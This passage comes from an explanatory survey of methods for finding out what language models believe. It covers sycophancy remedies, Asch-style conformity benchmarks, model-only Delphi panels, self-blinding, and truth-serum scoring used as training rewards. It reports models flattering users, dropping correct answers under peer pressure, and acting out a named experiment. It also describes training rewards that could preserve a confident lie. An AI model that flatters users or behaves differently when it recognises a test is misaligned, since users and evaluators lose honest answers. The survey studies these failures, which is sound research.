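The researchers then tried three ways to reduce sycophancy. They told the model not to be sycophantic, told it to restate the assertion as a question and answer that, or had a separate model do the rewriting so that the answering model never saw the assertion. Sycophancy on their statistical scale, where lower is better, was 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 with the direct instruction, 0.16 when the answering model did the rewriting, and −0.55 when a separate model did.

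Part of this improvement may come from the grading, because it is hard to find excessive agreement with a user who hasn't expressed a view. The questions also had no correct answers, so the results don't show that the replies came closer to what the models believed. Still, having a separate model rewrite the question suits an evaluator who wants the tested model's view before the user's opinion can influence it. IDEA collects private estimates before the experts see one another's for the same reason. Rewriting the question also discards whatever the user knows, but this evaluator doesn't need that information.

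### Agreeing with a group

In Solomon Asch's classic conformity study from the 1950s, people picked which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They gave the same wrong answer as the actors about a third of the time.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a similar test called BenchForm, with 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted peers who answered before the model did. The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after hearing its peers. Weng and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and reported these rates for the largest in each of five families:

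| What the peers did | Average of five models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 23.5% | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Were right in earlier rounds, then wrong | 31.3% | 37.9% | 15.3% |
| Were wrong in earlier rounds, then right | 47.2% | 26.6% | 43.2% |

The second row is partly reasonable behaviour, because peers with a good record deserve more trust. In the last row, models abandoned correct answers that their peers had also given. This is closer to distrust than to conformity, and it too has some justification if the model noticed the earlier mistakes. The rates also include any change from right to wrong, even to an answer that no peer gave, so some of the changes may be due to chance. BenchForm shows that peers have a large effect on these models, but not how much of it is excessive. (Whether panels of models drift towards agreement is a matter for the next section.)

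### Experiments the model has read about

Models' training data includes descriptions of Asch's conformity experiment, and Bose tested whether this affects the results. Some prompts told the model it was taking part in a replication of the experiment, while others described the task as routine group work. The task used either the standard lines from Asch's experiment or invented strings of symbols. Five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model answered.

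Bose ran four other experiments in the same way, on anchoring, framing, sunk costs and "minimal groups". The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. In minimal-group experiments, people favour their own group even if a coin flip created it. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Experiment | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
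|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Gap between gain and loss framing | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Extra willingness to continue after spending money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 points |
| Refusals to divide points between groups | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

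Conformity, like the framing effect described earlier, appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Naming it made little difference to anchoring. For the invented quantities, the anchoring index was always between 0.90 and 1.01, but using the anchor was arguably sensible because the model had no other information. The sunk-cost effect never appeared. In the group experiment, the model often refused to take part, and Bose's software at first logged the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognize curly apostrophes. The remaining data are hard to interpret because the model refused more often in some conditions than in others.

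The conformity experiment also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the rest of the table comes from gpt-oss-120b alone. Both Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time in all four conditions. When the prompt also described the 70B model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed in 46.2% of named trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling Asch's experiment in particular. With the same description, gpt-oss-120b conformed in 96.7% and 85.8% of these trials, respectively. None of the three models conformed when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded.

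Bose left two more experiments out of the main results. In one, the personality descriptions determined nearly every answer, so the experimental treatment could not have a meaningful effect. In the other, the model had to say how many people shared its preferences, but the "people" were repeated samples of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than a human group would.

These results are a warning for anyone who uses a well-known elicitation protocol on a model. Published Delphi studies often describe experts converging over successive rounds, so a model told that it is in the second round of one might narrow its range to match that pattern, even if the other experts' arguments did not persuade it. Bose didn't test elicitation protocols, so this is a conjecture, but it is easy to check. An evaluator can run the same steps with and without naming the protocol, then compare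 the results. The same comparison would reveal a safeguard that works only because the model recognizes a bias test and acts unbiased, a problem that also affects tests of honesty.

The model gpt-oss-120b may have recognized the experiment and acted it out, or the phrase "conformity experiment" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the model a false label, such as calling the line task an anchoring study, to find out whether it follows the label or the task.

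### Does the estimate move, or only the answer?

In some replies, gpt-oss-120b stated the correct answer and then overrode it, which looks like a clear case of an answer changing while the estimate stays the same. In one, it wrote that it was following the group's consensus, although the correct line was 15 units long. But the prompt had named the experiment, so the model may have been playing the part of an Asch subject. Its written explanation also may not reflect how it reached the answer.

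Gupta and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues that traced sycophancy to models' late layers, which overrode an internal representation that was already correct. This also suggests that a model's estimate can stay the same when its answer changes.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence in its first answer rose and fell with the advice. They measured that confidence from the probabilities of the final answer tokens, which an override in the late layers would also change, so we can't use this measure to distinguish between the two explanations.

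Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would read their answer or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that only correctness counted. A model that agreed just to please the user should have agreed less often when the user wouldn't see the answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, but a habit of agreement learned in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

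They also set 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero, choosing those that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and their general abilities barely changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers chose weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Giving in to a user and accepting a good correction therefore seem to share part of a mechanism. If a correction changes what a model believes, a user's unsupported claim may sometimes do so too.

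In Botas and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5 hardly moved towards the user's view in conversation but often went along with it when asked to write something. This difference is easier to explain if only the model's answer changed, and not its underlying estimate. A request for a leaflet is unlikely to change a model's estimate of a medical risk more than a direct statement of the user's opinion does. However, the two sets of prompts were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

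Asking in a fresh context would give the engineer the model's estimate without her opinion, but it wouldn't show whether the estimate changed in the original conversation. To test that, she could ask a question in the original conversation whose answer depends on the flaw but on which she hasn't given an opinion, such as how many warnings an automated security scan would produce. If the model agrees that the program is secure but still predicts a serious warning, her opinion has probably changed only its answer about security, not its estimate.

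## Do expert panels and repeated estimates work when models do the judging?

A panel of human experts is useful partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Researchers have tried to get the same benefit from language models by giving one model several roles, combining different models, or asking a single model for several estimates in one reply.

### Delphi with a model in every role

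Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi follows the steps of a human Delphi study, but models fill every role, including the facilitator's. The analyst first writes a set of personas. The five for cybercrime questions include a malware engineer who reasons from technical details and a compliance officer who thinks in terms of security standards. Each persona makes a private estimate with a plausible range, then revises or confirms it after reading an anonymous summary written by a model acting as mediator. The analyst combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean, or the median when a few very large values would distort the mean.

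The experiment behind the correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with real success rates, reported earlier, tested only part of this procedure. Lorenz and Fritz showed the personas how often various AI agents had succeeded at hacking tasks, left out one result, and asked for the missing figure. They then averaged five answers from a single round, with no summary or revision. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' mean success rate would have been off by 12 to 20. The models can make good estimates of this kind, but the test doesn't show that discussion improves them.

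The personas' ranges were less reliable. They contained the true rate in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

To test the full procedure, they used models to reproduce three studies in which human experts had answered questions whose true answers nobody knows. In the first, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed in writing malware with the help of increasingly capable AI. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points, so matching human experts this closely is not a demanding test.

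The second study, by Steve Barrett, Murray and colleagues, was about ransomware. The model panels came close to the human experts on probabilities but not always on counts. For the number of criminal groups, which started at 10, the human experts' median estimate with the most capable AI was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In the third study, by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, the human experts' median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was 120 mm. Both model panels gave about 65 mm, even though the study was old enough that it could have been in the models' training data.

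One ransomware question shows how discussion can make a good estimate worse. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid by victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous, and four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary with a mean of $254,000, it cut its estimate to $275,000 because it had been "an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others had included the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

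Murray and colleagues tested a human expert in a way that would also suit a panel of models. They sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to each of the false ones. An analyst could similarly plant a false estimate in the mediator's summary and see whether the personas challenge it or move their own estimates towards it.

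### Why five personas are not five experts

In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. Each panel ran on a single model and received only its own summary, so GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 could not influence each other's estimates. But the choice of model already mattered twice as much as the choice of persona in the first round. In the malware study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's averages by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

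Personas on one model share its training, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Suppose each panellist's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two panellists have correlation ρ. For a panel of n, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of five independent experts (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to σ²/5. If ρ is 0.9, averaging five personas reduces it only to 0.92σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.901σ². More personas can't bring it below 0.9σ², because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

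Discussion can make such a panel look more certain without making it more accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for averaged forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the members' forecasts

Suppose three personas give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and it happens. The squared error of the panel's average forecast is the members' average squared error (0.0967) minus the variance of their forecasts (0.0067), which is 0.09. If all three move to 70% after reading a summary, the variance falls to zero but the panel's error is still 0.09, so agreeing has not made its forecast more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between models, rather than from the final spread.

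Combining different models works better. Aitchison and colleagues had five models forecast 113 events and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used four different models. Removing Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Removing GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also supports combining different models. That 2026 study trained a program to weight the forecasts of 15 models, and the weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy.

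In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a simulated Delphi panel made up entirely of models. The panel would estimate how likely each claim is to be true in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They value the method because outsiders can repeat it and read the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and safety cases leave little room for error. In their example, seven independent claims must each have a probability of 99.3% for the whole argument to reach 95%. If each probability were 2.4 points lower, which is the gap between two personas in the ransomware study, the figure for the whole argument would drop to about 80%.

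*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) instead compares a model with a small panel of senior human experts. Google's Gemini, restricted to evidence from before each study's publication, matched the direction of earlier expert consensus on 84% of 32 items. It also matched the direction of a new panel's ratings on 95% of items in an insomnia questionnaire. The new panel is the better test because its conclusions couldn't have been in Gemini's training data. Matching the direction of a rating is still much easier than giving an accurate probability.

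### When agreement is evidence

Groups of models seem to agree more readily than groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each model one participant's answer from before the discussion. The model groups reached full consensus 34 or 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, depending on the type of model. Consensus among the models was not a reliable sign that they were right. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small open models sometimes agreed confidently on false claims.

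Models can share mistakes even if they never communicate. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions 25 times each and tried several ways of combining the answers, none of which was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, taking a model's most common answer left accuracy almost unchanged for three of the models and raised it by about 2 and 6 points for the other two. With only 100 questions, even the larger gain could be due to chance.

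Researchers gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35. This suggests that models share answering habits as well as knowledge. But a shared preference for the letter B would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that the models hold the same false beliefs.

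*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It used agreement between different models to choose among twelve solutions written by one strong model. On one set of problems, the chosen answer was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's most common answer.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider the type of question. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. On a maths problem with many possible wrong answers, they might give the same wrong answer only a tenth of the time when both are wrong, so an answer they agree on is right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.009), or 98%, of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the figure falls to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. If the two models always make the same mistakes, the second model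 adds nothing and the figure is 70%.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models often share mistakes in maths too. In one problem set, when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Analysts should therefore measure how often the models on a panel make the same errors on similar questions before treating agreement as evidence. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improves forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model, and giving each member different evidence helps prevent herding.

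### Five estimates in one reply

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one later and averaging the two. Jhang tested a version of this with models. The model gave either a single number or five estimates with weights that added up to 1, from which the program calculated a weighted average.

One question described Tomasz, who hikes with a camera and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. It asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

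0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%

An ideal respondent would give the same answer in both formats. Someone unsure whether the right probability is 1% or 3% should report the weighted average of the two as their overall probability. If the formats give clearly different results, at least one of them has distorted the belief. The five estimates are also not independent, since the model can see the earlier ones as it writes the later ones.

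Jhang compared the two formats in experiments on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, combined events and default options. Five of the six model settings were then used in 45 preregistered tests. Eleven tests showed an effect in a clear direction after a check for missing answers, but at least six of these measured biases in single answers and didn't compare the formats.

Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum that Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was an increase in error. gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should be 100% if it accepted the report. Asking for five estimates moved its answer a further 10.7 points below that. One possible reason is that no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers the average. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same task fell by 4.2 points. The anchoring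 results mentioned earlier were also mixed. With five estimates, the index for supposedly random numbers fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

Later experiments tested possible causes in four models that answered without extended reasoning. The first changed the response scale to test whether models were copying percentages from the question. On a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of answers repeated a number from the prompt. On scales from 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, at most 2% did, but average error rose by about 7 points. Most of the numbers in the prompts were too large to be valid answers on the shorter scales, so the drop in matches doesn't show that the models had been copying.

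Another experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Some questions asked the model to update a probability given new evidence. Others tested attribute framing by giving the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asking for the overall chance of success. Every question had an exact answer. The table shows the average errors and the average gap between the two framings, in percentage points.

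| What the model had to provide | Error on updating | Error on framing questions | Gap between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| The arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights made all three measures worse. Taking a plain average of the same estimates instead of a weighted one changed the results by less than 0.07 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates that the models wrote. Weighted estimates still had a lower framing error than single numbers, but mostly because of one model, Gemma 4. For the other three models, the error was 2.8 points higher on average with weighted estimates than with a single number.

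Showing the arithmetic worked best on these questions, but most questions about belief can't be answered with a formula. Jhang's results give little reason to expect that asking for five estimates will bring an evaluator closer to what a model believes.

### Hiding information from the model

People often try to reduce a model's bias by telling it to ignore something it has already read. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared this with removing the information. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that left them out, which showed what the model would have decided without knowing them.

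Christian and Mazor measured how far mentioning race and gender moved a model's answers, in log-odds. GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.85, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98% or 2%. Telling the model to ignore those details increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided if it hadn't known them increased it to 9.24. Qwen showed the same pattern. The instructions reduced the models' tendency to favour particular groups, but moved individual answers further from those the models gave without the information.

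Jhang found something similar with hindsight. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high setting, gave an outcome a probability about 4 points lower when it was told the outcome and had to ignore it than when it wasn't told. People usually make the opposite error and exaggerate how predictable the outcome was. The model may have overcorrected, but Jhang's experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Christian and Mazor's alternative, self-blinding, gives a fresh copy of the model a prompt edited to remove the sensitive details. The original model reads the copy's answer before giving its own. Both tested models usually followed the copy, and their decisions moved closer to the blinded ones.

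Christian and Mazor also tested 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. Showing it the answer of a copy that wasn't told which person was the user worked better, though some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, because the original model was still told which person was the user, so the same unintended bias could have affected how it treated the copy's advice.

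An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the blinded copy's answer directly. She should also edit the prompt herself, because in the disputes the models rarely asked for a blinded copy and often left out information it needed.

### Better estimates or a clearer view of one model

Some of these safeguards improve estimates of the world, while others are better suited to finding out what a particular model believes.

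| Safeguard | For estimating a fact | For measuring one model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Useful; stop one member's error from spreading | Useful; other answers have had no influence yet |
| Personas on one model | Probably a small gain | Risky; the answer may belong to the role |
| Summary and revision | Can spread good arguments or mistakes | Risky; the new answer may only reflect the panel |
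| Several different models | Useful when their errors differ | Little direct use |
| Repeated questions in fresh contexts | Reduce random variation | Useful for checking stability |
| Several weighted estimates in one reply | Mixed results | No clear benefit |
| Hiding information | Useful when the information is irrelevant | Useful for removing pressure, but not evidence |

For the last row, the blinded copy should see everything that bears on whether the program has a flaw. If the engineer hides part of the code along with her own opinion, the copy may have a different belief because it knows less.

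Other models can provide indirect evidence about what a model believes. If ten models of similar ability all report the same flaw in a program, the model that wrote the program and denies the flaw could probably have found it too. But their agreement doesn't show whether it did, and all ten might have made the same mistake.

Averaging a model's answers across personas can hide evidence needed to judge its honesty. Suppose the model, answering as the ordinary assistant, gives a 5% chance that its program has a flaw, while five personas give 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The personas' average of 40% may be a better guide to whether the engineer should delay the release. But a persona's answer isn't necessarily the model's own view, since one playing a suspicious auditor may say 60% because that is how auditors talk. The average also hides how far the ordinary assistant's answer was below all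 the others. To test the model's honesty, the engineer should keep the answers separate and use the ordinary assistant's.

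## Can scoring rules and comparison with peers make honest answers pay?

The ordinary assistant's answer can be dishonest even when it is kept separate. Economists have tried to get honest answers from people by paying them in a way that makes honesty the most profitable choice. The same formulas can score a model's answers, but the model isn't paid.

### Why a proper score rewards the truth

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. Under the quadratic score, her penalty is the squared distance between her report and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports q, her expected penalty is

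0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

An honest report of 0.7 costs her 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A report of 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. For any belief p, the expected penalty works out to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes. Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between her report and the outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so she would do best by exaggerating.

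Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a respondent the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and most methods for comparing respondents with their peers build on it.

The quadratic score penalizes small lies very lightly. A forecaster who reports a probability 0.1 away from her true belief worsens her average score by only 0.01. The proof also assumes that she cares only about her average score, but people often care about other things too.

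### When people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a refined version of the quadratic score called the binarized scoring rule. It pays in chances to win a fixed prize, here $8, so that even people who dislike risk should report honestly. Participants reported the chance that the experimenters had drawn a red urn instead of a blue one. The experimenters had told them the true chance, so any other report was false.

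If the chance of red is 80%, a participant who reports 80% has a 96% chance of the prize when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91%, 51% and 83%. The participant loses one percentage point overall but has a much better chance of the prize if the urn is blue.

Many participants made that trade, or misjudged it. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), found that more than 40% of reports were false among participants who saw the payoffs, and that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were biased towards the middle of the scale. When Danz and colleagues withheld the payoff information, false reports were much less common and the bias disappeared. Another group became less honest as they gradually learned the payoffs from feedback. A calculator that worked out the overall chance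 of winning removed the bias, but many reports were still false.

This bias can change what a study concludes. The researchers repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. They found the original gap in confidence between men and women only when they hid the payoffs. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Proving that honest answers earn the most therefore doesn't guarantee that people will give them, even if they want the prize.

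### A promise in the prompt and a reward in training

If an evaluator describes a scoring rule in the prompt, the model may imitate how people respond to incentives, including their mistakes. But its next conversation starts from the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) whatever score it receives.

Another approach is to train the model on the score. Software scores each answer and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can work even if the model has no desire for points and the prompt never mentions a reward. After enough rounds, the model may answer as though it were trying to maximize the score.

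Using the quadratic score for this would require known outcomes, and the score would then move the model's reports towards the facts. Like the other corrections against an answer key, this would improve the model's forecasts without showing what it originally believed. The evaluator also has no answer key for the questions that worry her most. Peer prediction doesn't need one because it scores each answer against other respondents' answers.

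### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The simplest way to score people against their peers is to pay them for agreeing with the majority, but this encourages anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, instead rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the others will choose each option. The score for an answer is

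ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. A second score rewards accurate predictions. It equals Σ xₖ ln(yₖ/xₖ), where xₖ is the actual share choosing option k and yₖ is the respondent's prediction of that share. This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose a survey asks scientists whether they have ever left a failed experiment out of a paper. Those who have done it predict that 50% of their colleagues will say yes, and those who haven't predict 20%. If each scientist treats her own prediction as exact and knows how the other group thinks, she can work out what each answer should earn:

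| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has left out an experiment | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| Has not | −0.18 | +0.09 |

A scientist who has done it expects half of her colleagues to say yes and the other half to predict that only 20% will. She therefore expects the geometric mean of the predictions to be √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.32, which would make "yes" surprisingly common, with a score of ln(0.50/0.32). By the same reasoning, an innocent scientist expects "no" to be surprisingly common. If 40% actually say yes, "yes" scores +0.33 and "no" scores −0.10. Innocent scientists who answer honestly then score slightly below zero, so a low score is not evidence of a lie.

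The method depends on people treating their own answer as evidence about others. Someone who knows only her own answer is right to give it some weight. Psychologists first described the tendency to do so as a bias, after students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than unwilling students did.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the Bayesian truth serum in 2012 to encourage researchers to admit to questionable research practices. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite that work as an encouraging early result. They tested the method where they could detect false answers. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, and a third of the items did not exist.

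The researchers told some participants that the top third by truth-serum score would each win $25. In the control group, the same prizes went to people chosen at random. The truth-serum group claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

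The researchers had told the truth-serum group that the method rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, and this message may account for some of the effect. In another experiment, the closest human parallel to training a model on a reward, they paid participants by score without explaining how the scoring worked. Participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments.

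An early attempt to apply the idea to language models, Goel's *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), involved no payments. Goel used questions that invite popular misconceptions and divided each possible answer's probability after the question by its probability after a question mark alone. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio, instead of the most probable one, raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B from 34% to 58%, but on questions about logical falsehoods, accuracy fell from 86% to 29%. Goel notes that the theory of incentives for crowds doesn't transfer directly to a model, because we can't assume that a model forms beliefs and reports them strategically.

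### Sixty-four samples as a survey

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) turned the truth serum into a training reward to reduce sycophancy. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached, and used 800 of them to train SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The software scored these responses against one another, without using the correct answers, then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the standard deviation. Training then made responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

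On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points. A comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly produced about the same results.

Suppose the user says "false" but 48 of the 64 responses (75%) say "true". If the geometric means of the predicted shares are 60% for "true" and 38% for "false", each "true" scores ln(0.75/0.60), or +0.22, and each "false" scores ln(0.25/0.38), or −0.42, so the training discourages agreeing with the user. But if the mean predictions were 80% and 19%, "true" would score −0.06 and "false" +0.27, and the training would encourage sycophancy. The predictions therefore have to become accurate before the training can discourage it. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise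 early in training for this reason, and it did in four of their five runs with truth-serum rewards, though none of the runs was repeated.

The theory treats the 64 responses as separate people. Each has a private signal, which is the answer its own reasoning reaches, and all the signals are drawn from one distribution that represents the model's belief. Each response then either reports its signal or repeats the user's opinion. No response has access to the whole distribution, so its own answer is evidence about how the others will respond.

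This is hard to justify, because the 64 responses differ only through random sampling and would be identical at temperature 0. The theory also assumes that the user's opinion affects only the final answer. Mytsyk and colleagues support this with responses that argue for one answer and then give the opposite one. But if the opinion also sways the reasoning, it has already changed the "private signal", and the result still scores as honest.

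Even if the assumptions hold, honest reporting has the advantage only on average across questions. Suppose the predictions are close to 50% and the model's distribution puts 90% on the user's view. Always agreeing with the user then scores 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honest reporting. When the distribution puts 10% on the user's view, agreeing scores −1.61 and honest reporting still scores 0.37. Honest reporting scores much higher over the two questions together, but the first question trains the model to agree with the user.

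### Rewards for saying the opposite, or nothing new

A model that always says the opposite of what it believes gets the same score as an honest one. Suppose we reverse every answer and prediction in the first example above. Then 75% of the answers are "false", the predictions for "false" have a geometric mean of 60%, and the majority still scores +0.22.

Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to lead an ordinary model to reverse its answers, because the model starts out close to honest and a mixture of honest and reversed answers scores worse than either alone. But if a model already reversed its answers on one sensitive subject, small steps towards honesty on that subject would also lower its score, so training would tend to preserve the lie.

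The training also can't correct a lie that a model tells confidently every time. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so every score is ln 1, or zero. Because the scores don't differ, the training has nothing to reinforce.

Training can also push a model into this state. Once the responses agree on an answer but still predict some disagreement, that answer is more common than predicted and is rewarded. In two of the training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion, so its sycophancy score looked perfect. The researchers could recognize the failure only because accuracy had dropped to about 50%, and measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers.

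They also trained the model with parts of the score and with related rewards. The table shows changes in percentage points when the model answered under an ordinary prompt.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Score for the answer only | +24 | −29 |
| Score for the prediction only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
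| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues have no tested explanation. One of their suggestions is that the prompt discouraged agreement by offering a reward for surprisingly common answers.

The last two rows are also hard to explain. The robust version has the strongest mathematical guarantee of honesty in small groups, yet it made sycophancy worse. Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee and did well. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger when the answer has been rare in the past. The researchers conjecture that this bonus for rare answers reduces sycophancy, but they note that the robust version's scores are also much noisier.

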